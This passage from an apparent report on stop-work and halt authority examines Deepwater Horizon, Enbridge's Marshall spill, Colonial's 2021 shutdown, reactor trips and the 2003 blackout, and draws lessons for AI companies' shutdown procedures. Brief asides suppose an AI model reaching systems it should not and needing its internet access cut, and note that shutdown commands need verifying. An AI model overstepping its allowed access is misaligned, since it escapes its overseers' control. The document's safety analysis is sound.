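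When the supervisor pressed the button, lights on the panel indicated that the sequence had started. But the meters showed no hydraulic fluid moving, and the rig stayed attached. The explosions had probably damaged the cables that carried commands to the seabed. If so, the seven-minute delay after the first explosion made no difference to the well, because a command sent immediately after that explosion would not have arrived either.

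The preventer also had an automatic backup meant to close the blades if the preventer lost power, hydraulic pressure and communication with the rig. Investigators found faults in both of the backup's control units, including a weak battery in one and a wiring error in the other, but they disagree about whether it worked anyway. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that the backup probably closed the blades that night, but that the blades could not cleanly cut the pipe, which had buckled under pressure. DNV, the engineering firm that examined the recovered preventer for the government, also found that the pipe had buckled out of position, but thought the blades probably closed two days later, when an underwater robot triggered them.

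The best opportunity to disconnect was probably in the nine minutes between the mud and the first explosion, when the cables were likely intact. Even then, the pipe might already have been out of position, and some gas had passed the preventer and was rising towards the rig. Disconnecting earlier might have cut off the fire's fuel without preventing the fire. So the confusion over command was a failure, but there is no good evidence that it caused the deaths or the oil spill.

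Stopping earlier in the evening would have been more useful. At about 8 p.m., the crew finished a test to check whether the well was sealed. Pressure in the drill pipe stood at about 1,400 pounds per square inch, when it should have stayed at zero. The crew accepted the explanation that heavy mud pressing down from above had caused the reading, which they called the "bladder effect", decided that the well was sealed, and carried on. OpenAI's responders did something similar with the alert of 27 June 2026.

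An alarm setting may also have caused delay. The rig's general alarm did not sound automatically when sensors detected gas, so a person on the bridge had to trigger it. The chief electronics technician testified that managers chose this setting because they didn't want false alarms waking people at 3 a.m. Transocean defended it as accepted maritime practice. The setting protected a tired crew's sleep, but it also meant the alarm would not sound until someone was sure enough to wake everybody.

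### What the US rules require

Before the Deepwater Horizon accident, BP and Transocean both had policies that let workers stop unsafe work. In its September 2011 report, the federal offshore regulator concluded that the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings contributed to the blowout. The regulator responded by putting the right to stop work into law.

In 2013, the regulator, by then called the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, added two sections to the rules on safety programmes in federal waters. Section 250.1930 of Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers stop-work authority, and section 250.1931 covers "ultimate work authority", which belongs to one person in charge of the whole facility.

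| | Stop-work authority | Ultimate work authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Everyone working there, including contractors | One person, whom the operator must identify |
| When it applies | When there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | At all times, with wider powers in an emergency |
| What the holder may do | Stop the work or decline a task | Decide when stopped work resumes; in an emergency, take whatever action they judge most effective |

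Anyone who receives an instruction to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job must then make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way, since abandoning a task halfway can create a new danger. Work may resume once the person with ultimate work authority decides the danger doesn't exist or has passed, and someone must record that decision in writing as soon as practicable.

A new deckhand can therefore stop a job that only the person in charge can restart. O'Brien and colleagues found the same asymmetry in medical trials. Offshore, it should make workers more willing to stop work, because they only have to judge that continuing looks dangerous, and somebody with more information will check. The rule doesn't require outside approval to restart, so a false alarm may cause only a short interruption.

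The section on ultimate work authority deals directly with what went wrong on Deepwater Horizon. The operator's programme must clearly define who is in charge at all times, and everyone must know who that is, including when command passes to someone else. If several facilities are attached or working close together, one person must have authority over all of them. But that requirement probably wouldn't apply to platforms joined only by many miles of pipeline, as Piper and Claymore were.

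The rules also require operators to train new workers on stop-work authority, mention it in the written safety analysis for each job, and review it at safety meetings. The repetition helps because a right that someone heard about only once, during induction, is easy to forget. On Piper, safety induction could consist of handing a newcomer a partly outdated booklet and telling them to read it.

An operator's procedures must let people stop work "without fear of reprisal". The regulator can act against a company whose procedures don't comply, but neither section gives a worker who loses a job over a stop any way to get it back. Most reprisals would also be hard to prove, because a company may just not invite a contractor back for the next job. North Sea workers called this "not required back".

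The "imminent risk" threshold leaves another gap. It covers a crane about to drop its load, but it may not cover an odd pressure reading that an experienced colleague has just explained away. A worker who believes the explanation sees no imminent danger, and even a worker who doubts it can't prove there is any. The rule would have given the Macondo crew a right to stop at 8 p.m. only if somebody had already recognised the reading as dangerous.

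### Why people don't use the right

Shortly before the accident, Transocean commissioned a study of its safety culture, with surveys and interviews of hundreds of employees ashore and on four rigs. The reviewers visited Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March 2010, about five weeks before the explosion. The presidential commission on the spill reported that 46% of the crew members surveyed felt some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% felt there weren't always enough people to do the work safely.

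The 46% figure comes from a question about colleagues' fears of reporting a danger, so it doesn't show that nearly half the crew would have refused to stop a job. But reporting is usually easier than stopping work, because the job continues while somebody else considers the report. If people were afraid to report, it seems likely that even fewer would have stopped an expensive operation. The reviewers also rated the rig relatively strong on many core aspects of safety management, so this kind of fear can exist even on a rig with a generally good safety record.

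Figures on how often workers step in are harder to find. In 2010 the RAD Group, a consultancy, surveyed roughly 2,600 employees in several industries and found that they intervened in only about two in five of the unsafe situations they noticed. One common reason for staying silent was that they expected the other person to become defensive or angry. The true share may well be lower, because respondents were reporting their own behaviour. The RAD Group also sells training intended to make workers intervene more often, and most of the situations were probably less serious than those that call for shutting down a platform. Still, if fear of a bad reaction stops people from speaking to a colleague, it probably matters even more when the colleague is a manager with a production target.

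Stories from the North Sea are similar. Rae recalled going to Piper's control room for an operator's signature on a permit to isolate electrical equipment and finding nobody there to help. Instead of raising the problem, he would get a coffee and come back later. The National Academies account describes no threats against him. Having to wait had become a normal inconvenience, and people don't usually stop work over those.

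Others describe more direct pressure. When the government presented Cullen's report to Parliament in November 1990, the opposition's energy spokesman, Frank Dobson, called on the industry to reverse "all the sackings and blacklistings" of offshore workers (Hansard, 1990). The energy secretary, John Wakeham, answered a later question by pointing to new safety committees, which gave workers rights to raise problems and call in inspectors, but neither man discussed a right to stop the job.

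Tombs (1990) argued that the problem began with whose opinions on safety companies considered legitimate. In his view, companies treated workers without managerial authority almost as outsiders, which distorted what managers heard. This makes a formal right to stop a job less useful than it looks, since a worker may still expect the supervisor to dismiss the reason.

For *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety*, Whyte (1999) interviewed offshore workers, onshore managers and government inspectors about the safety system that Britain introduced after Piper Alpha. He examined whether it had dealt with a long-standing fear of victimisation, which he considered a barrier to workers' involvement in safety. He concluded that the new system had failed to protect the workforce from risk. Whyte writes from an openly Marxist position and sets out to take the workers' side, so managers might describe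 the same platforms differently. But the workers' beliefs matter most here, because someone who expects to lose their job for stopping work will hesitate even if the company would never dismiss them.

Stop-work authority sometimes works. Colonial Pipeline used its own version of that authority to shut down its main fuel line in 2021, and grid operators have legal protection for some emergency decisions. On Piper Alpha, the control room operator stopped production within moments of the explosion. He had a button in front of him, the danger was obvious, and he had no reason to think anyone would object.

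The managers of Claymore and Tartan had at least as much formal authority as he did, but the fire was on another platform and stopping would cost their own platforms money. An on-call engineer at an AI company may face a similar situation if a model seems to be harming people outside the company while the company's dashboards look normal. The company could find out in advance how its engineers would react by surveying them anonymously with the question Transocean's reviewers asked about reprisals, though it would need to act on the answers sooner than Transocean had the chance to.

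## Pipelines: Enbridge's 10-minute rule and Colonial's early-morning shutdown

Control room operators at Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, could shut down an oil pipeline without asking anyone, and had to do so if they couldn't explain an abnormal reading within 10 minutes. In July 2010 one of the company's pipelines burst in Marshall, Michigan, and the operators failed to recognise it for 17 hours.

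The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the fullest account of the accident in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), which draws on transcripts of control room calls and interviews with staff.

### The alarms at Marshall

Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario, and Enbridge ran it from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. On Sunday 25 July an operator there was shutting the line down for a planned 10-hour stop. At 5:58 p.m. Eastern time, in the last minute of the shutdown, a corroded and cracked section of pipe burst in a wetland near the Marshall pumping station.

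Three alarms appeared almost at once, two about pressure and one because the station had shut itself down. Within about five minutes, the leak-detection software raised its most serious alarm. The software compares the flow in the pipe with the expected flow, and this alarm meant a lot of oil was missing.

Enbridge employed leak analysts to interpret these alarms. The analyst on duty blamed column separation, a gap that forms when the pressure in a pipe drops so low that some of the oil turns to vapour. Column separation makes the software unreliable, so his explanation gave everyone a reason to disregard the alarm. The alarm cleared by itself a few minutes later. Leak alarms normally cleared after a shutdown because the oil had stopped flowing, but the operators stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall once this one did.

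Column separation was a poor explanation for this alarm. It usually happens where a pipeline crosses high ground, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. Enbridge had attributed only three leak alarms on Line 6B to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall. The operators didn't check the elevation or the alarm history. Most of them had never dealt with a real rupture, but column separation was routine. One analyst said it accounted for three of the five calls he got in a typical shift.

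Enbridge's procedures required more than the staff did. With one or two signs of a leak, the operator had 10 minutes to rule it out. Three or more required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff. The NTSB counted three signs that evening. The line was already stopping, so the calls would have mattered most, because someone might have gone to Marshall and found the oil before dark.

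The night shift took over at about 8 p.m. One of its two shift leads, who supervised the operators, said nobody told him about the leak alarm. The new operator for Line 6B said he hadn't heard about the alarms either. Enbridge didn't require written notes at shift handovers.

### Two restarts and permission for a third

| Time (US Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday 5:58 p.m. | The pipe bursts |
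| 9:25 p.m. | A resident reports a strong smell of gas or oil; firefighters search but find no source |
| Monday 4:04 a.m. | The night shift starts the line |
| 5:03 a.m. | The night shift stops it |
| 7:20 a.m. | The night shift starts it again, with the on-call supervisor's approval |
| 7:52 a.m. | The night shift stops it again |
| 10:16 a.m. | A shift lead calls the regional manager in Chicago, who is willing to try a third start |
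| 11:17 a.m. | A gas company worker phones to report oil in a creek |
| 11:18 a.m. | Staff close valves on both sides of the break |

The leak alarms came back eight minutes after the first start. At 4:24 a.m., the operator told a shift lead that there was still almost no pressure beyond Marshall. Enbridge's procedure for column separation required the operator to stop the line if the gap hadn't closed within 10 minutes, but the shift lead and the night-shift leak analyst told him to keep pumping.

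Meanwhile, another operator had pointed the second shift lead to a draft procedure that the company had sent out for comment in May. Under the draft, the 10 minutes began only after the time needed to refill the pipe had passed. Staff were supposed to calculate that time before starting the line, but the shift lead estimated it at 20 minutes while the operator was already pumping.

The operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that either the pipe had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking". By 5 a.m. he was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour into the line, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. The second shift lead then told him to stop.

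After a stop like this, Enbridge's procedure called for field staff to check for a leak. If they found none, the on-call supervisor could allow a restart. No one went to look at the pipe. Instead, a shift lead phoned the supervisor at 6:35 a.m. with the leak analyst on the call. The supervisor said they could treat the alarms as a leak, or treat them as column separation and try again. The analyst called the alarm "false", and the supervisor told them to try again and watch what happened.

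The Sarnia operator was astonished when he heard about the second start. He told investigators that he had suggested a leak to both shift leads and the analyst, but the analyst dismissed the idea and he had other problems to deal with that morning. The line ran for another 32 minutes. At the end of his shift, the control room operator told Sarnia that it looked like a leak and that "something about this feels wrong".

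On the morning shift, a new operator saw in the data that pressure had fallen suddenly the evening before, and he told his shift lead. The other shift lead then asked the regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipeline. The manager didn't think it was necessary, because the weather was perfect and people would have smelled a rupture and phoned. Residents had in fact been calling 911 since the previous evening, but the dispatchers hadn't contacted Enbridge.

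The Tyee's *Marking 20 years* (2012) reports that this manager had held a senior operations job in Enbridge's US business in the late 1990s and knew why the company had adopted the 10-minute rule. If so, the problem wasn't that the reason for the rule had been forgotten.

Enbridge failed to recognise the leak for more than 17 hours, then started closing the valves about a minute after the gas company worker phoned. About 843,000 gallons of crude oil spilled, 81% of which staff had pumped into the broken pipe during the two restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil. By July 2012 the cost had passed $767 million.

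A rough calculation shows how much the rule could have saved. The two restarts lasted 91 minutes and pumped about 683,000 gallons. If staff had stopped at 4:24 a.m., 20 minutes into the first one, and kept the line off until somebody had inspected it, then at the same average rate they would have pumped

683,000 × 20/91 ≈ 150,000 gallons.

The total spill would have been about 310,000 gallons, a little over a third of the actual figure.

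### Why the 10-minute rule failed

Enbridge had adopted the rule because of almost the same mistake in March 1991, when another of its pipelines broke in Grand Rapids, Minnesota. Staff in Edmonton blamed column separation and faulty instruments, kept pumping for more than an hour, and spilled 1.7 million gallons. The company then told the US regulator that operators would shut a line down after any abnormal change "for which a reason cannot be established within a 10-minute period".

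That wording makes pausing the default, but even a wrong reason can satisfy it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is stricter because it requires staff to determine conclusively that an alert is false.

If column separation, a gap in the oil, had been the only problem, pumping should have closed the gap and raised the pressure. The pressure didn't rise, which showed that the theory was wrong, and the large difference between the oil going in and the oil coming out was further evidence against it. But the staff took each bad reading as a sign that the gap was bigger than they had thought. The draft procedure made this easier by giving them more time to wait for the pressure to rise.

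Better wording wouldn't have been enough. The separate procedure for column separation had a firm 10-minute limit, even when the diagnosis was right, and the staff broke it. One operator told investigators that they had become used to exceeding the limit. The NTSB compares this to the Challenger space shuttle accident, before which managers had gradually come to treat departures from technical requirements as normal.

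Enbridge's managers believed that the rule would keep any leak small. The company's worst-case spill estimate for Line 6B assumed that staff would recognise a leak and close the valves within eight minutes. An unenforced rule can be dangerous because other people make plans that depend on it.

The transcripts suggest that the delay happened because everyone deferred to somebody else. Fear of punishment does not explain it well. According to the NTSB, operators had the final authority to stop the flow "without the fear of repercussion from the company", though that may describe the policy better than the operators' feelings.

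The night operator had three and a half years' experience and assumed that the shift leads knew at least as much as he did. The shift leads saw their job mainly as managing people, and Enbridge didn't regularly test their technical skills. They and the on-call supervisor relied on the leak analyst. The person with the authority to stop was therefore relying on a specialist who thought the operator was making the judgement. The analyst's instructions told him to leave the decision about starting the line to the operator, and he said afterwards that it was the operator's job to work out whether there was a leak.

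Escalation didn't correct the error, because the on-call supervisor and the regional manager both accepted the explanation they were given. Requiring approval for a restart adds safety only if the approver asks for new evidence. A supervisor who had insisted on sending someone to Marshall at 6:35 a.m. would have prevented the second restart.

The procedures also gave too much weight to the analyst's choice of words. A restart needed approval from the on-call supervisor or regional management if he called the alarm valid, but no approval if he called it false. An analyst who wrongly called an alarm false therefore also removed the main check on his mistake.

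The rule was also a poor fit for this accident because it covered when to stop a running pipeline. Line 6B was already shutting down when it burst, and restarting it caused most of the damage.

### What changed after Marshall

Enbridge retrained its control room staff on the 10-minute limit and barred operators and supervisors from overriding approved procedures. It doubled emergency simulator sessions to two a year and introduced written handovers. It also added technical specialists to support the operators and told leak analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid. The last change stops analysts from proposing a restart, but an analyst who wrongly calls an alarm invalid could still mislead everybody.

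The company also made more senior people available to staff who needed help, including the control centre's director and a senior vice president, and gave them specific questions to ask. The questions are probably more useful than the seniority. If operators start to feel they should call a vice president before stopping a line, the change could slow them down.

At the time of the accident, Enbridge's control room reported to the vice president for customer service, who also oversaw delivery scheduling. Enbridge afterward moved the control room under the senior vice president for operations. The NTSB doesn't blame the restarts on pressure to deliver oil, but it makes sense to separate the people who may need to interrupt a service from the people who promised it to customers.

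Three days after the rupture, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the US pipeline regulator, ordered Enbridge to show that Line 6B was safe before restarting it. PHMSA rejected the company's first plan and required at least four excavations and a pressure test. Oil didn't flow again until 27 September, two months after the control room had been ready to try a third start based on a phone call.

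In July 2012 PHMSA proposed a fine of nearly $3.7 million, which Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB* describes as a record. Of the 24 alleged violations, three were for failing to stop the pipeline when the alarms appeared and 11 were for failing to follow procedures. Canada's National Energy Board inspected the Edmonton control room that August and September to check whether it complied with Canadian rules.

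PHMSA issued new US rules on managing pipeline control rooms before the Marshall accident, although they did not take effect until 2011. NTSB wanted PHMSA to also require team training for control room staff and regular competence checks for everyone involved in operating decisions. The existing requirement for competence checks covered operators but not the shift leads, analysts and supervisors who had influenced them.

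### Colonial's 70 minutes

Eleven years after Marshall, control room operators at Colonial Pipeline also shut down a pipeline without knowing whether anything was wrong with it. Colonial's pipeline carries petrol, diesel, jet fuel and heating oil from Gulf Coast refineries as far as New York Harbor, and supplies nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast.

Joseph Blount, then Colonial's chief executive, described the company's May 2021 shutdown to a House committee a month later (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*). Just before 5 a.m. Eastern time on Friday 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's business network. A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted some of Colonial's systems and wanted money for the key.

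The employee told the operations supervisor in the control room, who issued a stop-work order for the whole pipeline. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 a.m. and by 6:10 had confirmed that all 5,500 miles had stopped. Carrying out the order took about 15 of the slightly more than 70 minutes that had passed since the note was found.

Blount doesn't explain what happened in the 55 minutes or so before the shutdown began. Staff presumably spent some of that time reaching the supervisor and confirming the attack, and they may have spent some preparing to stop safely. He also doesn't say when he or any other executive heard about the attack. An executive could have joined the discussion before 5:55, so his testimony doesn't prove that the supervisor acted alone. But he attributes the order to the supervisor, mentions no executive approval, and calls the shutdown "our employees' decision".

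Fortune (2021), reporting on Blount's Senate committee testimony the day before, called the shutdown his own decision. The testimony is better evidence of who gave the order, although Blount had an interest in presenting the shutdown as a trained response by capable staff. He did take personal responsibility for paying the ransom.

Colonial's policy gave everyone from the chief executive to field operators the authority to stop work if they believed the safety of the company's systems was at risk. This policy was broader than the US offshore rule, which requires an imminent risk of serious harm. A ransom note in the business network might not have met the offshore standard, because nothing had yet gone wrong with the pipeline.

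### More than five days without the pipeline

Colonial began returning all its lines to service on the evening of Wednesday 12 May, about five and a half days after the shutdown. Staff were running some local lines by hand within hours, but most of the system stayed off. Colonial can carry more than 100 million gallons on a normal day, so the shutdown may have held up about half a billion gallons of fuel.

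Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and much of the eastern United States ran short of fuel. Blount apologised for the panic-buying and shortages. The company paid a ransom of $4.4 million, most of which the Justice Department recovered, according to Fortune (2021). The ransom resulted from the attack, but the shutdown probably made the company more anxious to pay, since Blount said he paid to have every possible tool for restarting quickly.

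Restarting was slow because Colonial had to search its systems for malware and make sure the pipeline was physically sound without its normal control data. Employees drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the line and collected readings by hand.

In May 2022 PHMSA proposed a penalty of $986,400 and alleged that Colonial's failures to plan for a manual restart and shutdown had "contributed to the national impacts" of the shutdown (Luczak, *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline*). Simper reports that the regulator had inspected Colonial's control rooms in 2020 and told the company about the alleged failings shortly afterwards. If so, Colonial was warned about its restart plans several months before it needed them.

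The law firm Vinson & Elkins objected to the penalty in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*. The firm pointed out that PHMSA wanted $846,300 because Colonial lacked a plan for manual operation, even though no fuel leaked, and suggested that the regulator may have been using its safety powers for political ends. A company that expects a fine after a precautionary stop might well hesitate the next time. However, PHMSA objected to the poor preparation, not the stop itself, and a company that can restart safely has less reason to avoid stopping.

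### Whether Colonial was right to stop

The case for stopping is that criminals were inside the company's computers, and nobody knew how they had got in or whether they had reached the separate network that controls the pipeline. Blount argued that in that situation, shutting everything down was "the surest way" to contain the damage. If the attackers had interfered with the pumps or hidden a drop in pressure, the result could have been a spill like Marshall's in a much larger system.

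The case against stopping was that the ransom note was in the business network, and Blount mentions no sign that morning of trouble in the pipeline controls. A shutdown was certain to interrupt supplies to airports and emergency services in order to prevent a harm that was only possible. A narrower response would have been to disconnect the two networks and keep the fuel moving, but that would have worked only if the malware hadn't already crossed over, and nobody knew whether it had. Running the whole line by hand would have required the kind of plan PHMSA says Colonial lacked.

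Colonial's findings by June don't settle the argument. Investigators believed that the attackers had used an old remote-access account that should no longer have been in use. Blount said the company's response had stopped the malware from spreading, but he gave no evidence that it had been about to reach the pipeline controls. If the malware couldn't have reached them, the shutdown was needless in hindsight. But the supervisor couldn't have established that in an hour, and the company still needed days to check its systems.

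The supervisor stopped the pipeline on Friday morning, and if Colonial had been able to restart it by lunchtime, few drivers would have noticed. Most of the disruption came from the days that followed, when executives, outside experts and federal officials were all involved. Taking away the supervisor's authority would have kept fuel flowing for a few more hours at most, unless the executives had been willing to run the pipeline without knowing whether its controls were safe.

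### Explaining an alarm and ruling out the danger

An Enbridge operator's formal power to stop a line was about as broad as Colonial's stop-work authority, since he could use it for any reason he thought was in the interests of safety. Stopping would also have been much less disruptive for Enbridge. Line 6B had already been off for 10 hours, and leaving it off for a few more would have delayed some deliveries, whereas Colonial's supervisor was cutting off fuel to a large part of the country.

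The biggest difference was probably the warning itself. A ransom note has no innocent explanation, so the Colonial supervisor knew the attack was real and only had to decide how to respond without knowing its extent. Enbridge's alarms had a familiar, harmless explanation, and once the staff accepted it, they no longer felt uncertain. It would therefore be unfair to conclude simply that one control room was bolder.

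An on-call responder at an AI company is more likely to see an alert like Enbridge's, which has a ready harmless explanation, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June 2026. The NTSB criticised Enbridge's procedures for not requiring staff to rule out a leak before accepting another cause. A halt rule could include this requirement by basing the decision on what the responder has ruled out instead of what the responder thinks is happening. Such a rule would have stopped both pipelines, because nobody in Edmonton had ruled out a leak at 4:24 a.m., and nobody at Colonial had ruled out malware in the pipeline controls at 5:55 a.m. eleven years later.

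## Nuclear plants and power grids: authority given to the control room

Enbridge's operators had the authority to stop a pipeline, but they misjudged what the alarms meant. Operators at American nuclear plants have similar authority and much more help in using it. Equipment automatically shuts the reactor down if certain readings go too high or too low, written procedures cover many other cases, and someone who can approve unusual measures is always in the control room. Grid operators in Ohio also had the authority to act on 14 August 2003, but they didn't use it, and a blackout spread across an area with about 50 million people.

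### Automatic and manual trips

A nuclear reactor makes heat through a chain reaction in its fuel. A reactor trip, or scram, stops the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods into the core, where they absorb the neutrons that sustain it. The protection system trips the reactor automatically when a measurement such as pressure passes a set limit. Operators can also trip it manually with buttons or switches in the control room.

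Automatic trips shut down a reactor without anyone's approval in emergencies that engineers foresaw. Operators can trip the reactor manually in other emergencies, or when a reading is heading for its limit but hasn't reached it. O'Brien and colleagues recommended the same combination of automatic and manual shutdown for AI models.

Pressing the shutdown buttons doesn't always stop a reactor on the first try. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* describes how operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama pressed the two buttons for a manual shutdown in June 1980. All 185 control rods should have gone fully into the core, but many stopped partway and the operators had to repeat the procedure. AI developers should likewise check that a model has stopped after they run the shutdown command.

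### Who may trip a reactor

US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules bar a plant's owner from letting anyone operate the controls without an operator or senior operator licence, with a narrow exception that covers trainees. A senior operator may also direct the other licensed operators, under the definition in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations. Whenever the reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and a licensed operator must be at the controls.

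Plant procedures typically make the shift supervisor responsible for safe operation and authorize them to take whatever action that requires, including tripping the reactor (shutting it down rapidly). The operator at the controls can generally trip the reactor without waiting for the supervisor if a reading has passed its limit and the automatic system hasn't responded, or if the reactor seems to be in danger. The plant manager doesn't need to approve either decision. Some procedures also let the shift manager order people out of the control room if conditions change.

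A nuclear plant pays a senior operator to be in the control room around the clock, which is expensive but means that approval takes only a short conversation. An AI company that relies on a list of deputies can get approval only if one of them answers the phone.

### Departing from the licence in an emergency

Tripping the reactor is an ordinary use of the controls, but sometimes the safest action would break the plant's licence. The licence includes technical specifications, which are detailed limits on how the plant may run. Nobody can write limits that suit every possible accident, so following them could occasionally make an accident worse.

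Section 50.54(x) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations deals with this problem. It allows a plant to take reasonable action that departs from its licence or technical specifications if three conditions hold:

- There is an emergency.
- The action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety.
- No action within the rules that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent".

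Section 50.54(y) requires approval of the action from at least a licensed senior operator. The NRC clarified in 2008 that this is the lowest rank that can approve it. A more senior person can be involved, but the shift doesn't have to find one. A newer set of reactor rules in the eCFR uses almost the same test, but also lets a "generally licensed reactor operator" approve.

The words "immediately apparent" seem to give operators some protection from being judged in hindsight. An engineer with a week to study the problem may find a solution that would have complied with the licence, but the operators only had to consider what they could see at the time. They still face scrutiny. When the NRC proposed the rule, it told a House subcommittee that plants would have to report any such action promptly.

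AI developers could put a similar clause in their own internal rules, with the same duty to report its use promptly.

### Training and written criteria

The NRC can leave these decisions to the people on shift partly because it tests them. Licence candidates take part of their operating test on a simulator, which may copy the control room of a particular plant. They can practise a trip repeatedly without shutting down a real reactor, and examiners can watch what they do when several alarms go off at once.

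Plants also have written procedures for particular alarms and faults, such as a stopped turbine or a loss of outside power. If a procedure requires a trip when a reading passes a certain value, the operator doesn't have to convince anyone that the situation is serious enough. A manager who objects has to explain why the operator should have ignored the procedure.

Procedures are less helpful in an accident that nobody foresaw. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and still needs cooling. The operators misread the state of the plant and used their authority to cut back the emergency cooling water. This made the accident worse, and part of the core melted.

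Corcoran, Porter and colleagues (1981) expected the next serious threat to be different from the one at Three Mile Island. They suggested organising the operator's work around "safety functions", the actions that prevent the core from melting or limit the release of radiation, and ranking them by priority. This lets an operator respond to a loss of core cooling before knowing what has broken. On-call staff at an AI developer could similarly cut off a model's internet access if it is reaching systems it shouldn't, and investigate afterwards how it got there.

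### Counting trips as a performance measure

A company that gives staff the authority to stop may also measure them in a way that discourages it. The NRC tracks how often each reactor shuts down unexpectedly, using this formula:

unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours = (scrams in the past four quarters ÷ hours the reactor ran) × 7,000

Seven thousand hours is about a year of operation at 80% availability. A reactor with two scrams in 8,000 hours would score 1.75. If its operators then tripped it by hand, the score would rise to about 2.6, even if the trip was the right decision. The NRC compares scores with set thresholds, and a bad score can bring extra inspections.

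The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) reports that some in the industry complained that counting manual scrams sent managers and operators the wrong message and might lead someone to delay a necessary scram to protect the plant's figures. The industry proposed counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead, and the NRC agreed to a six-month trial.

The trial didn't settle whether operators were delaying trips. NRC (2002) reported that the 13 participating plants recorded the same eight events under both measures. NRC staff reviewed the 92 scrams reported across the industry in 2000 and found 13 that the new measure would probably have missed. The NRC kept the existing measure because the new one was less complete and would not have removed the incentive to avoid a manual trip.

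The NRC had good reason to reject the replacement, which still counted unplanned manual shutdowns. But its reply didn't show that the original worry was wrong. Eight scrams are too few to reveal a change in behaviour, and the data didn't include trips that operators considered but decided against. A better test would measure how long crews waited after a reading called for a manual trip, and whether they waited longer when their plant was close to a threshold.

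The industry's complaint that counting scrams makes operators hesitate had become less prominent by April 2026. That month, in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, Riti (2026) argued on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, for abolishing a separate measure of scrams with complications. The paper mentions past concerns about how such measures affect operators' decisions, but it mainly objects that the measure is redundant, partly because the NRC already counts every unplanned scram, manual and automatic. It would be odd for the industry to rely on this count if it still thought the count made operators hesitate. However, the NRC also follows up every unplanned scram with at least a basic inspection, so staff may have reasons to avoid one even if they never look at the figures.

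AI developers often track service uptime, which creates the same problem. They could report halts that met the written criteria separately from outages caused by mistakes. They should also record cases where the criteria called for a halt and nobody ordered one, since those would look like successes in the uptime figures.

### What Ohio's operators could have shed

Grid operators can use load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. This partial restriction may affect customers who did nothing to cause the problem. Operators can't make the system safe by turning everything off, because that would cause the blackout they are trying to prevent.

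*When manual load shedding is necessary*, from the regional reliability organisation MRO, gives two main reasons for shedding load. Demand across a wide area may exceed supply, or local equipment may be carrying too much power. The emergency in Ohio was an overload of local equipment. When a power line fails, its electricity moves to other lines, which heat up and sag. If one sags into a tree, it fails too and adds to the load on the remaining lines.

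FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, lost three major lines in this way. The times below come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

| Time (US Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | FirstEnergy's alarm system fails |
| 3:05 p.m. | The first major line fails |
| 3:32 p.m. | The second fails |
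| 3:41 p.m. | The third fails |
| About 3:45 p.m. | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 4:05:57 p.m. | A fourth line, Sammis-Star, shuts off under the extra load |
| About 4:10 p.m. | The grid starts to break apart across the north-east |

The investigators used computer models to estimate how much load the operators needed to cut. Before 3:41 p.m., cutting 500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron would have kept Sammis-Star running, though it might not have saved the third line, which was already touching a tree. Just before Sammis-Star failed, the operators would have needed to cut 1,500 megawatts. After it failed, cutting load could no longer stop the blackout.

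The blackout affected 61,800 megawatts of demand. An early cut would have been about 0.8% of that, and the last possible cut, about 25 minutes later, would have been about 2.4%. The sizes of these cuts come from models, but the Task Force concluded that timely load shedding would have stopped the blackout from spreading beyond northern Ohio.

FirstEnergy may not have been able to make such a large cut in time, because it could disconnect only a few circuits remotely. Its plan for energy shortages involved sending staff out to switch off groups of customers in turn, which is too slow when lines are failing every few minutes. It also had no automatic load shedding for this kind of failure.

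After the blackout, the grid's reliability organisation, NERC, required FirstEnergy to be able to cut 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes of an order. Had FirstEnergy been able to do so that day, an order at 3:45 p.m. would have taken effect by 3:55, about ten minutes before Sammis-Star failed. A supervisor who acted decisively without that ability might still have been too late.

### Why nobody shed load

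FirstEnergy's dispatchers didn't need an executive's approval to shed load. NERC's operating policies gave them the authority to do it, and the responsibility to do it when the system required it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the dispatchers didn't understand their situation well enough to use that authority.

For most of the afternoon, FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms as a sign that their lines were working. A neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned at 2:32 p.m. about a line that had briefly shut off, and again at 3:19. A FirstEnergy operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times between 3:35 and 3:46, with increasingly urgent reports of unstable voltage. At 3:56, FirstEnergy staff still thought the trouble was outside their system and that AEP "must have lost some major stuff".

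Some of the staff had better information than others. At 3:42 p.m., one operator told the company's computer support team that something was seriously wrong with the monitoring system, but there is no sign that he told the other operators then. Staff kept separate handwritten logs, and the operator responsible for voltage worked across the hall. A wall display of the grid might have shown everyone which lines were out, but the control room did not have one.

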